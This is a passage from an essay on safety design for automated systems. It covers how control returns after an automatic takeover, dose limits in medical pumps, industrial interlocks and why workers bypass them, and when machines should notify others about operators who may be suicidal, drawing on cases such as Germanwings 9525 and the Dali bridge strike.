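The system should return control when the danger has passed and the operator is able to use it. An F-16, for example, can be clear of the ground within seconds, but its pilot may need almost half a minute to recover from fainting. The system should therefore leave the aircraft in a state that is safe with nobody flying it, such as a gentle climb, and be ready to act again.

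LeClair and colleagues describe several ways to end a recovery in a civil aircraft. The autopilot can stay on until the pilot disconnects it, switch off, or go back to what it was doing before. Staying on is safest when the pilot may be unconscious. The last option is flawed because, if the pilot was flying by hand, it returns control to the person who was about to fly into the ground.

| Takeover | When control should return | What the operator needs to know |
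|---|---|---|
| Ground collision avoidance | When the aircraft is clear of the terrain and the pilot responds | That the system flew the recovery, and whether it can act again |
| Emergency landing | When a pilot deliberately cancels it | Where it is going, and what it can't do |
| Emergency braking | When the obstacle has gone or the driver steers clear of it | What the car braked for |
| Stop for an unresponsive driver | When the driver shows in more than one way that they are awake | Where the car is stopping, and how to cancel |

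A driver who wakes up and grabs the wheel may still be confused. The car should let them brake immediately, since braking is rarely a mistake, but it should wait for a second sign that they are alert, such as eyes on the road, before letting them accelerate or change lanes.

LeClair and colleagues want visible and audible signals both when a takeover begins and when it ends. An operator who has been unconscious will miss the first signal and may miss the second, so the message should stay on the display until they acknowledge it. The machine should also keep a record. After the 2016 recovery, the F-16 instructor didn't know whether the student had woken up in time or the aircraft had recovered automatically. He found out only when he and the student watched the recording from the head-up display.

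The operator and the machine must also not keep overriding each other, as the captain and MCAS did on the Lion Air flight. Once an operator has deliberately cancelled a takeover, the machine should take control again only if it has new evidence, such as a reading from a second sensor that confirms the danger.

Handing control back can create another conflict if the operator's hands or feet are still in the wrong place. Suppose a car brakes to a stop 2 metres from a wall while the driver's foot is still flat on the accelerator. If the car releases the brakes and accelerates at 3 m/s² as the pedal commands, it will hit the wall in a little over a second, before a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react can lift their foot. The car should keep the brakes on until the driver releases the pedal.

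## Dose limits, machine interlocks and who may bypass them

A takeover lasts seconds or minutes, but the limits on drug pumps and factory machines apply all day, so they interfere with ordinary work much more often. People find ways around them, sometimes for good reasons, but some of these workarounds have been fatal. The designer has to decide where to set a limit, who may bypass it, and on what terms.

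### Patient-controlled pain relief

A clinician sets the size of each dose from a patient-controlled pain pump and the length of the lockout, during which pressing the button has no effect. The patient chooses only when to request a dose. About 14 million patients a year use such pumps, according to an estimate in The Hospitalist's *Addressing The Joint Commission's Concern About Opioid-Induced Respiratory Depression*.

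Ideally, the lockout would last until the previous dose had taken full effect. *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* reports that lockouts commonly last six minutes, while opioids take 7 to 15 minutes to reach their peak effect. With a drug that peaks at 15 minutes, a patient could receive two more doses before the first peaked. A ten-minute lockout would reduce that to one. Even so, earlier studies found that the length of the lockout made little or no difference to pain relief or side effects, perhaps because few patients press the button at every opportunity.

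Drowsiness is also a safeguard, because opioids usually make people sleepy before they slow breathing dangerously. A patient who has had too much falls asleep, stops pressing the button and gets no more until the drug wears off. This can protect the patient even if the clinician has set the dose somewhat too high.

The Hospitalist warns that a patient who falls asleep and stops pressing the pump's button isn't always safe. The last dose can keep taking effect during sleep. Some pumps also deliver a continuous background infusion, which doesn't stop when the patient stops pressing. Califano and colleagues list high background infusions among the risks for patients who already take opioids long term.

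The safeguard fails when someone other than the patient presses the pump's button. A relative may see a sleeping patient frown and press it so that the patient won't wake up in pain. The pump can't detect who pressed it. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued an alert about such cases in 2004, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Patient controlled analgesia by proxy* (2016). Rick Croteau, one of the commission's directors, said in Drug Topics' *JCAHO issues alert on PCA by proxy* that relatives who want to relieve suffering "can cause a deadly incident".

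Yet some patients are too young or too disabled to press the button, so hospitals let trained nurses or parents press it for them. *The Society for Pediatric Anesthesia recommendations for the use of opioids* describes a review of 10,079 children treated this way, whose average age was four. There were 39 serious events that required resuscitation, about one for every 260 children, and no deaths. A third of those events involved babies under three months old.

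Trained helpers can check how sleepy a child is before they press the button, replacing a safeguard the child can't provide. A pump linked to a breathing monitor could make a similar check on every request, whoever made it. If the monitor failed, the pump should withhold the dose and alert a nurse, because brief pain is less dangerous than an overdose.

### Dose limits in hospital pumps

Clinicians program most other hospital pumps, so a mistake endangers the patient rather than the person giving the command. Even so, the pumps' records show how people respond to limits over millions of commands.

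A smart infusion pump compares each dose with soft and hard limits in a built-in drug library. Clinicians can confirm a dose above a soft limit, but they must change a dose above a hard limit or stop using the dose-checking software. Many pumps also warn about a large change in the rate of a running infusion.

*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions given at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The researchers work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps.

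| Alert | Number of alerts | Average share overridden | Alerts for each infusion that clinicians changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft limit | 1.26 million | 92.9% | 16 |
| Large change in rate | 2.57 million | 97.8% | 46 |

A soft limit can be worth having even if staff override 93% of its alerts. If a nurse takes five seconds to dismiss an alert, staff spend about 78 seconds for each infusion that someone changes, or nearly four minutes for alerts about rate changes. Either is time well spent if it occasionally prevents a serious overdose. Alarm fatigue is probably a bigger drawback than the lost time.

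Hard limits accounted for 68% of the infusions that clinicians changed after an alert. This figure makes hard limits look more effective than they were, because the study counts every hard-limit alert as a successful catch. The records also don't show how many of the original doses would have hurt anyone. Clinicians ran about 4% of all infusions without the dose-checking software, so neither kind of limit applied to them.

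*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* provides better evidence of harm prevented. It examined more than 370,000 infusion starts in a newborn intensive care unit, where the pumps blocked 160 attempts to exceed a hard limit, including some at 7 to 29 times the maximum dose. Hardly anyone would intend to give a newborn doses that high, so blocking them almost certainly did what the nurse wanted. Clinicians overrode 79% of soft-limit alerts, but they changed or cancelled 2,093 infusions after such alerts.

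A limit can't catch a mistake that stays below it. A soft limit of three times the usual rate will catch a nurse who types an extra zero, but not one who doubles the rate by accident. A limit of one and a half times the usual rate would catch both, but it would also trigger an alert whenever a doctor deliberately prescribed a high dose.

Before using a dose limit on patients, hospitals can test whether it catches dangerous entries without flagging correct ones. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* studied the errors that staff in a newborn unit had reported. The researchers then programmed pumps for two imaginary babies, weighing 1 kg and 3.5 kg, both correctly and with mistakes such as 2, 5 or 10 times the intended rate.

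### Automated insulin delivery

Many people with diabetes wear an insulin pump and a glucose sensor, with software that adjusts the pump. In most of these systems, the software changes the background insulin every few minutes and the user requests an extra dose at meals. The software suggests a dose based on the meal, the current glucose level and the insulin still active in the body. The user can accept the suggestion or change it, up to a maximum set in advance.

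Unlike a pain pump, an insulin pump lets the user choose the size of the dose, partly because the user knows about a meal before the sensor can detect its effect. If glucose later falls, the software can reduce the background insulin, but it can't take back what the pump has already delivered. The maximum dose is therefore an important protection against entering too large a dose by mistake.

If the sensor fails, the software can no longer calculate how much insulin the user needs. These systems normally return to a preset background rate and alert the user, because people who depend on a pump need some insulin all the time and switching it off would not be safe for long. US rules for insulin pumps that take commands from a separate controller require treatment to stay safe when communication fails, and give a preset delivery rate as an example of how to do this. The US Food and Drug Administration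 also advises makers of closed-loop devices, which measure their own effect and adjust to it, to provide a fallback mode.

The alert matters because the software will no longer cut the insulin when glucose falls. If the sensor keeps sending readings but they are wrong, a cap on the insulin the software can deliver by itself limits the harm.

### Guards, two-hand controls and enabling switches

Besides interlocked guards, many factory machines have two-hand controls, which make the worker hold down two buttons at once so that neither hand can be in the machine.

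The buttons of a two-hand control must be far enough from the machine that it stops before a hand can reach it. If a press takes 0.25 seconds to stop, a hand moving at 1.6 m/s can travel 0.4 metres after letting go, so the buttons must be more than 0.4 metres away. The control protects only the person holding the buttons, because a colleague can still reach in.

Sometimes a worker has to be near the moving parts, for example to watch a tool while adjusting it. *Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, from the German accident insurers' association (DGUV), describes handheld controls for this purpose. They let the worker move the machine from inside the danger area, but only slowly, and letting go of the button stops it immediately. In the half second a worker might need to let go, a machine moves about 12 centimetres at 0.25 m/s and a metre at 2 m/s.

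Many enabling switches have three positions, and the machine moves only while the worker holds the switch in the middle one. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the machine, which protects a worker who faints or clenches a fist in fright. Aircraft control sticks lack this protection, because a startled pilot's pull still counts as a command.

### Keeping the safety system separate

In a chemical plant, one system usually controls temperature and pressure, and a separate safety system shuts the process down if either leaves its safe range. The safety system should have its own sensors, computer and valves, so that a fault in the control system doesn't also disable the protection.

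Suppose the normal controls fail dangerously once in ten years, and the safety system fails to respond once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, a dangerous event should happen once in 1,000 years. Switching the safety system off even occasionally makes a large difference:

| When the safety system is off | Expected time between dangerous events |
|---|---|
| Never | 1,000 years |
| 5% of the time, chosen at random | 168 years |
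| 5% of the time, during which a quarter of control failures occur | 39 years |

The last row is the most realistic for many plants, because operators tend to bypass protections during start-ups and repairs, when the process is least predictable.

### How often workers defeat guards, and why

For a 2006 report by the German accident insurers, available from DGUV, 940 people estimated what share of safeguards in metalworking companies had been permanently or temporarily defeated. Their average estimate was just under 37%. Safety specialists employed by the companies estimated just under a third. An English press release from DGUV changed this to at least 37% of all stationary industrial machines, but a machine can have several safeguards, so the two shares can differ. Nobody had counted the defeated safeguards or machines.

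DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in 2024, covers more industries. Its 839 respondents estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on the rest. The surveys asked about different things, so this doesn't show that the problem has shrunk since 2006. In wood and metal companies, the newer estimate was 39.6%. The researchers also recruited people through trade fairs, journals and social media, so the respondents may not be typical.

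The 2006 report is more informative about why people defeat safeguards, because inspectors also examined 202 cases in which they had found a defeated safeguard or workers had pointed one out. About a quarter of the machine operators said defeating it made the work faster or more productive. Others wanted to see the process, clear faults more easily or set up the machine faster. In over 9% of cases, the work was impossible with the safeguard in place.

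Few of these operators seem to have been looking for danger. Only 3% regarded defeating a safeguard as a sporting challenge, although 29% said they accepted the higher risk. On a scale from 1 to 6, the operators rated the danger at 2.53 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.23. If the specialists were right, many of the operators underestimated the danger, so even a soft paternalist could support protecting them.

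The newer survey found that people defeat safeguards most often for troubleshooting (named by 63.3% of respondents), followed by setting up and repairing machines. According to another DGUV publication, many of the affected machines offer no safe way to do these jobs. Respondents reported frequent or permanent defeating more often for movable guards (45.4%) than for devices such as light barriers and two-hand controls (14.9%), which workers find less of a hindrance.

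Half the respondents said a superior had known about a defeated safeguard. Where managers tolerated defeating safeguards, respondents estimated that it affected 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and 36.8% reported a resulting accident, compared with 17.9%. Tolerance may encourage workers to defeat safeguards, but managers may also tolerate the practice because their machines are hard to use with the safeguards in place.

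### When a bypass kills, and when a lock gets in the way

On 23 April 2004, an explosion at the Formosa Plastics factory in Illiopolis, Illinois, killed five workers and severely injured three. An interlock was supposed to keep a reactor's bottom valve closed while the reactor was under pressure. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022), which refers back to the board's investigation of the explosion, a bypass allowed the valve to open on a full, hot reactor. Flammable gas escaped into the building and exploded. An interlock like this protects a worker who wrongly believes the reactor is empty or is standing at the wrong one, so the worker's confidence is a poor reason to bypass it.

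Time pressure can add to the danger. At a Bayer CropScience plant in West Virginia in 2008, workers rushed to restart a pesticide unit and departed from the written procedure. The Chemical Safety Board found that Bayer had also bypassed safety devices (Claims Journal, 2011). A tank exploded and killed two workers.

The fire at Kuraray's plastics plant in Texas on 19 May 2018 involved both a disabled interlock and a protection that was too hard to use. While looking for the cause of a blocked transfer during a start-up, operators disabled an interlock that would have cooled a reactor automatically when the pressure became too high. The interlock would probably have helped, because an operator had started the same cooling by hand earlier that morning and the pressure had fallen. Kuraray had a procedure for bypassing interlocks, but nobody used it.

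The operators could also have opened an emergency valve to send gas to the flare, where it would have burned safely. But its switch was under a locked cap, and to open it they had to fill in a form and get a supervisor's approval. Neither operator asked for approval. The second high-pressure alarm sounded at 9:01, and at 10:28 the relief system released ethylene into an area where contractors were working. The ethylene caught fire, and 23 workers were hurt.

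The form alone can't explain the failure, since 87 minutes were available. CSB also found that neither the procedures nor the training covered when operators should open the valve. Two operators had received 552 alarms in under three and a half hours and were trying to stay within an environmental limit on gas sent to the flare. The board's main criticism was that the relief pipe pointed sideways towards people. After the fire, Kuraray made the valve open automatically at the second alarm.

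A protection that works as designed can also put people in danger. On 26 March 2024, the container ship Dali lost electrical power as it approached the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The blackout stopped a cooling water pump, and the ship's automation shut down the main engine to prevent damage. NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* records that the ship hit the bridge about four minutes after the power failed, killing six highway workers.

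The engine's automatic shutdown followed the ship classification rules of the time, according to The Maritime Executive's *Finding Loose Wire in Dali's Switchboard Took a Month*. The NTSB's investigation summary, *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), concludes that the shutdown endangered the ship. A running engine might not have saved the bridge, because the ship had also lost its steering. But even a ruined engine would have been a small loss compared with six lives and a bridge that will cost at least $4.3 billion to replace. The NTSB wants the ship's manager to make sure similar engines in its fleet don't shut down automatically for this reason. In a narrow channel, the system should warn the crew and let them keep the engine running.

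### A procedure for bypassing a protection

The CSB quotes industry guidelines that call for approval, a time limit, a visible list of disabled protections and a permit system to make sure staff restore them. The table applies these ideas to two common jobs.

| Question | Clearing a jam in a press | Replacing a faulty pressure sensor on a reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Who may authorise it? | The supervisor, or the designer in advance through a built-in mode | An engineer who knows the hazard, together with the shift manager |
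| What reason goes in the record? | Where the jam is and why the guard must be open | The fault, and every interlock that uses the sensor |
| How long does it last? | Until the jam is clear, with a limit of 15 minutes | Until the end of the shift, when the next manager must approve it again |
| What stays protected? | The press moves only slowly, under an enabling switch | A second sensor and the relief valve still work, and nobody may begin a start-up |
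| How does it return to normal? | The worker closes the guard, and the press tests the guard's switch before running at full speed | A technician tests the whole interlock, and a second person confirms that it works |

The person who wants the bypass should not be the only one to approve it, because the pressure to finish the job affects their judgement. A supervisor may be under the same pressure, as the German survey suggests, so someone outside production should also read the records. A patient using a pain pump should not be able to shorten the lockout, since the drug may have impaired their judgement. They should be able to call a nurse, who can examine them and ask a clinician to change the settings.

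The time limit on a bypass matters because people forget to restore the protection, or go home and leave the next shift to assume that it works. In the 2006 German study, workers who had defeated a safeguard for a particular task left it defeated for automatic operation in 69% of cases. When the time runs out, a press can stop. Stopping a reactor halfway through a reaction may be dangerous, so its control system should warn staff early enough to finish the repair or shut down safely.

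Operators should need permission to remove a protection but not to use one, such as an emergency valve. When people are in danger, operators should also be able to override, without permission, a protection that exists only to save equipment. In both cases, the system can record the action and managers can ask questions afterwards.

### What frequent bypassing shows

If every shift opens the same guard to clear the same jam, the problem is probably the guard's position or how often the machine jams, not the workers. If only one shift does it, the cause is more likely to be training or pressure from a manager. Hospitals can look for the same kind of pattern in their pump records. In the newborn unit, 17% of infusions produced most of the alerts, which clustered around particular patients and drugs. Adjusting the limits for those drugs would do more good than telling nurses to take every alert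 seriously.

Suppose a soft limit produces 500 alerts a month and nurses change the dose after 20 of them. Raising the limit slightly might reduce this to 100 alerts and 18 changes. The hospital should raise the limit if the two lost changes were minor adjustments. But if one of them prevented a fatal overdose, the hospital should keep the limit and look for a better way to recognise harmless doses.

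A long series of harmless bypasses doesn't show that a limit is unnecessary. Suppose that opening a guard to clear a jam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an injury. A worker who does this 200 times a year has an 82% chance of going a year unhurt, and may reasonably feel that it is safe. Twenty such workers would have about four injuries a year between them. The danger would remain if the guard were removed, and punishing workers for opening it wouldn't stop the jams that give them a reason to. DGUV suggests a safe reduced-speed mode and automatic monitoring of the interlocks, so that workers have less reason to defeat the guard and find it harder to do so.

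## Commands that may be suicidal, and telling other people

Workers who bypass a safety guard usually want to get a job done, and a better machine would remove their reason for bypassing it. A few operators, however, intend to harm themselves. Their commands can look ordinary, and blocking a command does not relieve the distress behind it. Another person may be able to help, so the designer has to decide when the machine should contact someone.

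People who are thinking about suicide can talk to someone at any hour by calling or texting 988 in the United States, or by calling Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland.

### Germanwings Flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings Airbus A320 left the cockpit while the aircraft was cruising from Barcelona towards Düsseldorf. According to the *Final Report* (2016) by BEA, the French accident investigator, the co-pilot then deliberately set the autopilot to descend, and the aircraft flew into a mountainside in the Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

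The investigators found no fault in the aircraft. The autopilot carried out a valid command, although the target altitude was far below the mountains. The A320's hard limits on angle and load made no difference, because they prevent a loss of control, and the aircraft was under control until it hit the ground.

The descent took ten minutes. After about three minutes, a controller first asked the crew about their altitude, and the Marseille control centre called the aircraft 11 times without an answer. The ground-proximity warning sounded for the last 25 seconds, but a warning can't help when the operator intends the outcome it warns about. The captain couldn't get back in because regulators had required stronger cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001, assuming that any attacker would come from the cabin. BEA wrote that a door can't address a risk that could be present on either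 side of it.

### Taking control from the ground

Three weeks after the Germanwings crash, Klaus Dieter Scheurle, the head of Germany's air traffic control agency, suggested reconsidering systems that would let people on the ground take over an aircraft in an emergency. He thought the technology could take a decade to develop, according to Associated Press' *Germanwings crash could prompt remote override tech review* (2015). Researchers had begun work on the idea in 2005, in the SOFIA project. Controllers had about seven minutes between their first unanswered call and the impact, so a working system might have saved everyone on board.

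NATS, the British air traffic service, feared that ground takeover would cause worse problems than it solved. It asked who would be accountable, when controllers should activate the system, and whether attackers would try to get into it. It also argued that only the pilots have all the facts in an emergency. That argument is weak for Germanwings, where the only pilot in the cockpit was the danger, but good for most flights that look similar from the ground. For example, a crew that loses cabin pressure also descends quickly and may be too busy with oxygen masks to answer the radio, so a controller who took over would interrupt the right manoeuvre.

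The security objection is harder to answer. Today an attacker has to get into the cockpit, but a remote link could give one attacker control of many aircraft. Suppose ground takeover prevented one deliberate crash a year. If attackers broke into the system once every 20 years and crashed more than 20 aircraft each time, they would destroy more aircraft than the system saved.

An onboard automatic landing system, such as Autoland, could work without a remote link. But it won't stop a pilot who intends to crash if the pilot can cancel it. Without a way to cancel it, a false activation would leave a healthy crew unable to control the plane.

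### Why most alarms about intent would be false

An automatic takeover meant to prevent deliberate crashes needs something to trigger it. Suppose one flight in 20 million ends in a deliberate crash, and a detector catches every one but also raises a false alarm once in a million flights. Over 20 million flights, it would raise about 20 false alarms and one true one.

| False alarm rate | False alarms for each true one | Share of alarms that are correct |
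|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 flights | 20,000 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 flights | 200 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1 million flights | 20 | 4.8% |
| 1 in 20 million flights | 1 | 50% |

In the third row, the system takes control of 21 flights for each deliberate crash. If more than one takeover in 21 ended in a crash, the system would cause more crashes than it prevented.

These figures are probably too favourable. BEA searched its own and international records back to 1980 and found 12 events in which a crew member had crashed or might have crashed an aircraft deliberately, or in which a mental disorder had affected safety. Only seven were fatal, and investigators could not establish intent in every one. Airlines made hundreds of millions of flights over that period, so deliberate crashes are probably rarer than one in 20 million flights. The manufacturer would also struggle to prove that the detector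 was good enough. Showing with 95% confidence that it raises fewer than one false alarm per million flights would take about 3 million flights without one.

It also isn't clear what such a detector would measure. The Germanwings co-pilot had flown on 35 days in the previous three months, and no pilot who flew with him reported a concern about his mental state.

Psychiatric screening has a similar problem. Most of the specialists BEA consulted opposed extensive psychiatric evaluation of every pilot because sudden psychosis is rare and unpredictable, people can hide their symptoms, and healthy pilots would be grounded while they waited for pointless checks. BEA instead recommended closer follow-up of pilots with a history of psychiatric illness. Most people with depression are no danger to anyone, so even this follow-up should aim to keep pilots well and flying where possible.

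### Commands that are wrong whatever the reason

A machine doesn't need to judge an operator's intent when every plausible reason for a command calls for the same response. Suppose a pilot flying over mountains sets the autopilot to descend below the peaks. If the pilot turned the dial too far, misread a chart or is short of oxygen, leveling off above the peaks does what the pilot wants, or would want with a clear head. If the pilot intends to crash, leveling off protects everyone else. Even a pilot who has lost cabin pressure and needs to descend quickly still wants to level off above the peaks.

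The autopilot could therefore begin the descent and level off at the lowest safe altitude, using a terrain map like the one in the F-16's collision avoidance system. Near an airport, it would need to allow a normal approach. This rule limits where the aircraft may go, and the software can check it without deciding whether the pilot is suicidal, confused or careless.

Such a limit would have stopped the descent that the Germanwings co-pilot selected, but he could still have crashed the plane by hand. In three of the fatal events on BEA's list, a pilot had disengaged the autopilot first. Extending the limit to manual flight would create a new danger, because a pilot landing on a river after losing both engines also appears to be flying into the ground. The autopilot limit is still worth considering because it would catch honest mistakes and might interrupt a suicidal crisis. BEA thought another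 person's presence might do the latter by breaking the narrowed thinking common in such a crisis, but nobody has shown that an autopilot's refusal has the same effect.

### Air India Flight 171

On 12 June 2025, an Air India Boeing 787 crashed shortly after taking off from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) found in its preliminary report that the switches controlling fuel to the two engines had moved from "run" to "cutoff" one second apart. According to Fortune (2025), one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he hadn't. The AAIB drew no conclusion about the cause.

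The switches have a lock that should prevent accidental movement. The aviation website Live from a Lounge reports that the FAA warned in 2018 of possible problems with the lock on Boeing 737s, which have similar switches, but didn't make inspections compulsory. By July 2026 investigators had found no defect in the Air India aircraft's lock, according to Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch* (2026). They were still examining the thrust control module, according to IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026).

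A working lock would not show that anyone meant to cut off the fuel, because a person can operate a lock through a habitual movement made at the wrong moment. The investigators had also not finished examining the other equipment. They have conducted a psychological autopsy, which reconstructs a dead person's state of mind from records and interviews. Reuters' *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026) notes that their court filing did not identify the person or disclose any findings. The AAIB complained that speculation blaming the pilots had made some witnesses unwilling to talk.

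The final report was still not public on 18 November 2026. That day, the Indian government told the Supreme Court that the investigation was nearly over and asked for two to three more weeks (Mohanty, 2026, *'Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages'*).

A designer can consider a safeguard without knowing why the switches moved. Just after take-off, cutting off the fuel to two working engines removes the thrust the aircraft needs to climb. The engine controls could accept the first cutoff, in case that engine is on fire, but keep fuel flowing to the other engine unless the crew confirmed the second cutoff with a separate action. If both engines had already failed, the controls would have to allow both cutoffs at once, because the crew may need to turn the fuel off and on again to restart them.

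This interlock could help after a slip or a deliberate act, but asking for confirmation would not stop someone determined to complete the act. It might not help after an electrical fault, depending on where the fault was. The interlock could also fail and keep feeding fuel to an engine that the crew needed to shut down. Before adding it, the manufacturer would have to show that this danger was smaller than the one the interlock removed.

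### What BEA and EASA recommended after Germanwings

Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European aviation regulator EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. A flight attendant could then unlock the door if the remaining pilot collapsed or turned dangerous. Reuters' *France Urges Tougher Pilot Checks After Germanwings Crash* (2016) reports that BEA saw possible benefits but declined to endorse the rule. BEA pointed out that a second person had failed to prevent some earlier crashes, and that an extra person might be a security risk.

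BEA also considered new doors, including ones that crew members could open from outside with a fingerprint. It recommended no change, because it thought attacks from the cabin were a greater threat than suicidal pilots.

Most of the other recommendations concern people on the ground. EASA says it proposed psychological evaluation before pilots start commercial flying, drug and alcohol testing, and support systems within airlines. BEA wanted similar support that other pilots help run, and limits on what a pilot loses by admitting to illness.

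The airline industry normally accepts up to a 1% risk that a pilot will become incapacitated, because the other pilot can take over. A second pilot offers much less protection against a pilot who is deliberately crashing the aircraft, so BEA suggested a target of 0.01% for mental disorders that could lead someone to do this. A hundredfold reduction makes sense if a second pilot would save 99 out of 100 flights after an ordinary incapacitation. BEA doubted that medical checks could reach the target.

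### What the co-pilot's doctors knew

The controllers who called the Germanwings aircraft could do nothing more to stop it, but several doctors had known weeks earlier that the co-pilot was ill. Two weeks before the crash, one of them diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. The doctors wrote sick notes, which he did not always pass on to the airline. No doctor alerted the airline or an aviation authority.

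They had reasons to stay silent. German law allowed up to a year in prison for breaching medical confidentiality. It made a general exception for averting an imminent danger, but did not define "imminent danger". BEA's survey found that this kind of uncertainty leads doctors to report only obvious threats. In Canada, Israel and Norway, by contrast, doctors must report a pilot whose illness threatens public safety.

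BEA asked the World Health Organization and the European Commission to promote clear reporting rules that would protect doctors from legal risk. The German pilots' union wanted strict data protection rules to accompany them, according to Reuters.

A duty to report can also discourage patients from seeing a doctor. The co-pilot's insurance would have paid him about €60,000 if he lost his licence, roughly the cost of his training, but nothing for his lost income. The BEA found evidence that some depressed pilots refuse medication because taking it would ground them, while others take it secretly and keep flying.

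To see how this could affect safety, suppose 1,000 pilots become depressed and ten of them will become dangerous. Assume that dangerous pilots are as likely as the others to see a doctor, and that doctors recognise the danger. All the numbers are invented.

| Rule | Pilots who see a doctor | Dangerous pilots among them | Dangerous pilots stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors may only persuade, and succeed half the time | 800 | 8 | 4 |
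| Doctors report every depressed pilot, who then loses pay | 400 | 4 | 4 |
| Doctors report only dangerous pilots, who keep their pay | 700 | 7 | 7 |

Persuasion stops at least as many dangerous pilots as the harshest rule does, and leaves 400 fewer pilots without treatment. This is why BEA wanted regulators to adopt its recommendations together, and warned that adopting only some could be counterproductive. Some employers already reduce what workers lose by admitting to illness. The French nuclear industry, for example, moves unfit workers to other jobs on the same pay.

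A machine that reports its operator can have the same effect. If drivers expect their car to call the police whenever they mention despair, some will stop talking near it, and others will switch the feature off.

### Machines that already call for help

Automatic emergency calls from cars and phones mostly come after a crash, when there is less doubt that someone needs help. Since 2018, new car models in the European Union have had to include eCall, which dials the emergency number 112 after a serious crash and sends the car's location. An inflated airbag is strong evidence of a crash, and an injured driver would nearly always want the call.

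A phone's evidence is weaker because it has to detect a crash from sudden movements and sounds. After Apple added crash detection to its phones and watches in 2022, dispatchers near American ski resorts began receiving automatic calls from the devices of skiers who had only fallen or stopped hard. The devices sound an alert and count down before calling, but a skier whose phone is under a thick jacket may not notice them.

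These false calls take time from real emergencies. If a dispatch centre receives 30 a day and spends four minutes checking each, its staff lose two hours a day. The phone could avoid many of these calls by continuing to measure movement during the countdown, since someone who is still skiing is probably conscious.

An automatic message should also separate what the machine has measured from what it infers. During the Colorado emergency, Autoland broadcast that the pilot was incapacitated, although both pilots were conscious. The message "Automatic landing in progress, no pilot response" would have been accurate if nobody had touched the controls, and controllers would still have known to clear the runway.

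### The Andersons' medication robot

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, worked on a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. If a patient refuses, the robot either accepts the refusal, reminds them again later, or contacts the clinician in charge. It weighs respect for the patient's autonomy against the harm and lost benefit that a missed dose could cause. The clinician enters how serious these effects could become and how many hours they would take to develop.

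The robot can therefore accept a patient's refusal of a painkiller they don't need, but call about a heart drug before missing it becomes dangerous. It should call early enough for someone to act. If serious harm begins six hours after a missed dose and a clinician needs an hour to respond, the robot must call within five hours of the missed dose. It can leave the patient in control until shortly before that limit, as a car with automatic braking does with its driver when there is an obstacle ahead.

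Calling a clinician intrudes less than forcing the medicine on the patient, because the clinician can ask why the patient refused. The patient may have felt sick after the last dose, or may have decided against treatment. The robot can't account for a reason it hasn't been given, so a competent patient's refusal should lead to a conversation. The clinician should not treat the robot's call as evidence that the patient is confused.

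### What AI companies have said about self-harm

A person can tell a chatbot directly that they want to die, which they can't do with a pedal or a switch. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, to protect users' privacy, though it might refer imminent threats against other people. The next month it said that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, it would try to contact their parents, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach the parents and harm was imminent.

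In December 2025, Anthropic described a banner that directs users to crisis lines and other support when a conversation with its chatbot Claude suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. The user decides whether to contact them, which preserves privacy but may fail someone who is no longer able to ask for help.

OpenAI's distinction between adults and minors resembles Mill's, but age is only a rough guide to capacity. An adult in a psychotic episode may be less able to weigh a decision than a calm 17-year-old. Contacting parents can also make things worse if they are the source of the distress, so a young person should be able to name another trusted adult in advance.

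### When to tell someone

Whether to notify depends on the severity and probability of the harm, the operator's consent, and what the call is likely to achieve. Let *p* be the probability of serious harm without a call, *L* the size of that harm, *r* the chance that the person called can prevent it, and *C* the cost of calling. A call is worth making when:

*prL* > *C*

The drawbacks of telling someone include lost privacy, an unwanted visit, and the chance that the operator will avoid the machine in future. Consent given in advance reduces these drawbacks. Suppose *L* is 100. Telling a friend whom the operator has chosen prevents the harm 30% of the time, with drawbacks scored at 0.5. Calling emergency services prevents it 50% of the time, with drawbacks scored at 3.

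| Probability of serious harm | Net benefit of calling the friend | Net benefit of calling emergency services | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.2 | −2.5 | Call nobody |
| 10% | 2.5 | 2.0 | Call the friend |
| 50% | 14.5 | 22.0 | Call emergency services |

The value of *r* explains why timing mattered so much on the day of the Germanwings crash. An automatic message during the descent would have alerted controllers up to three minutes sooner, but they couldn't have stopped the descent. An earlier message might have achieved more. BEA found that the co-pilot had repeatedly selected a dangerously low altitude while alone in the cockpit on that morning's previous flight. If the airline had received an alert about those selections, someone could have asked him to explain them during the hour the aircraft then spent on the ground in Barcelona.

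Such an alert should go to a person who can ask questions, and should not be enough on its own to ground the pilot. An odd setting alone isn't enough to infer suicidal intent, because pilots may sometimes turn the dial too far or test it. The airline would first need to check recorded flights to see how often this happens.

The machine should normally tell the operator before it calls anyone, so that they can correct a mistake. It should skip this step only if the operator can't respond, there is no time, or telling them would probably hasten the harm. It should tell the recipient only what they need to know. An employer may need to know that a pilot is unfit to fly, but only the pilot's doctors need the diagnosis. Similarly, a car can send its location and report that it has twice blocked acceleration towards a wall, without labelling its driver suicidal.

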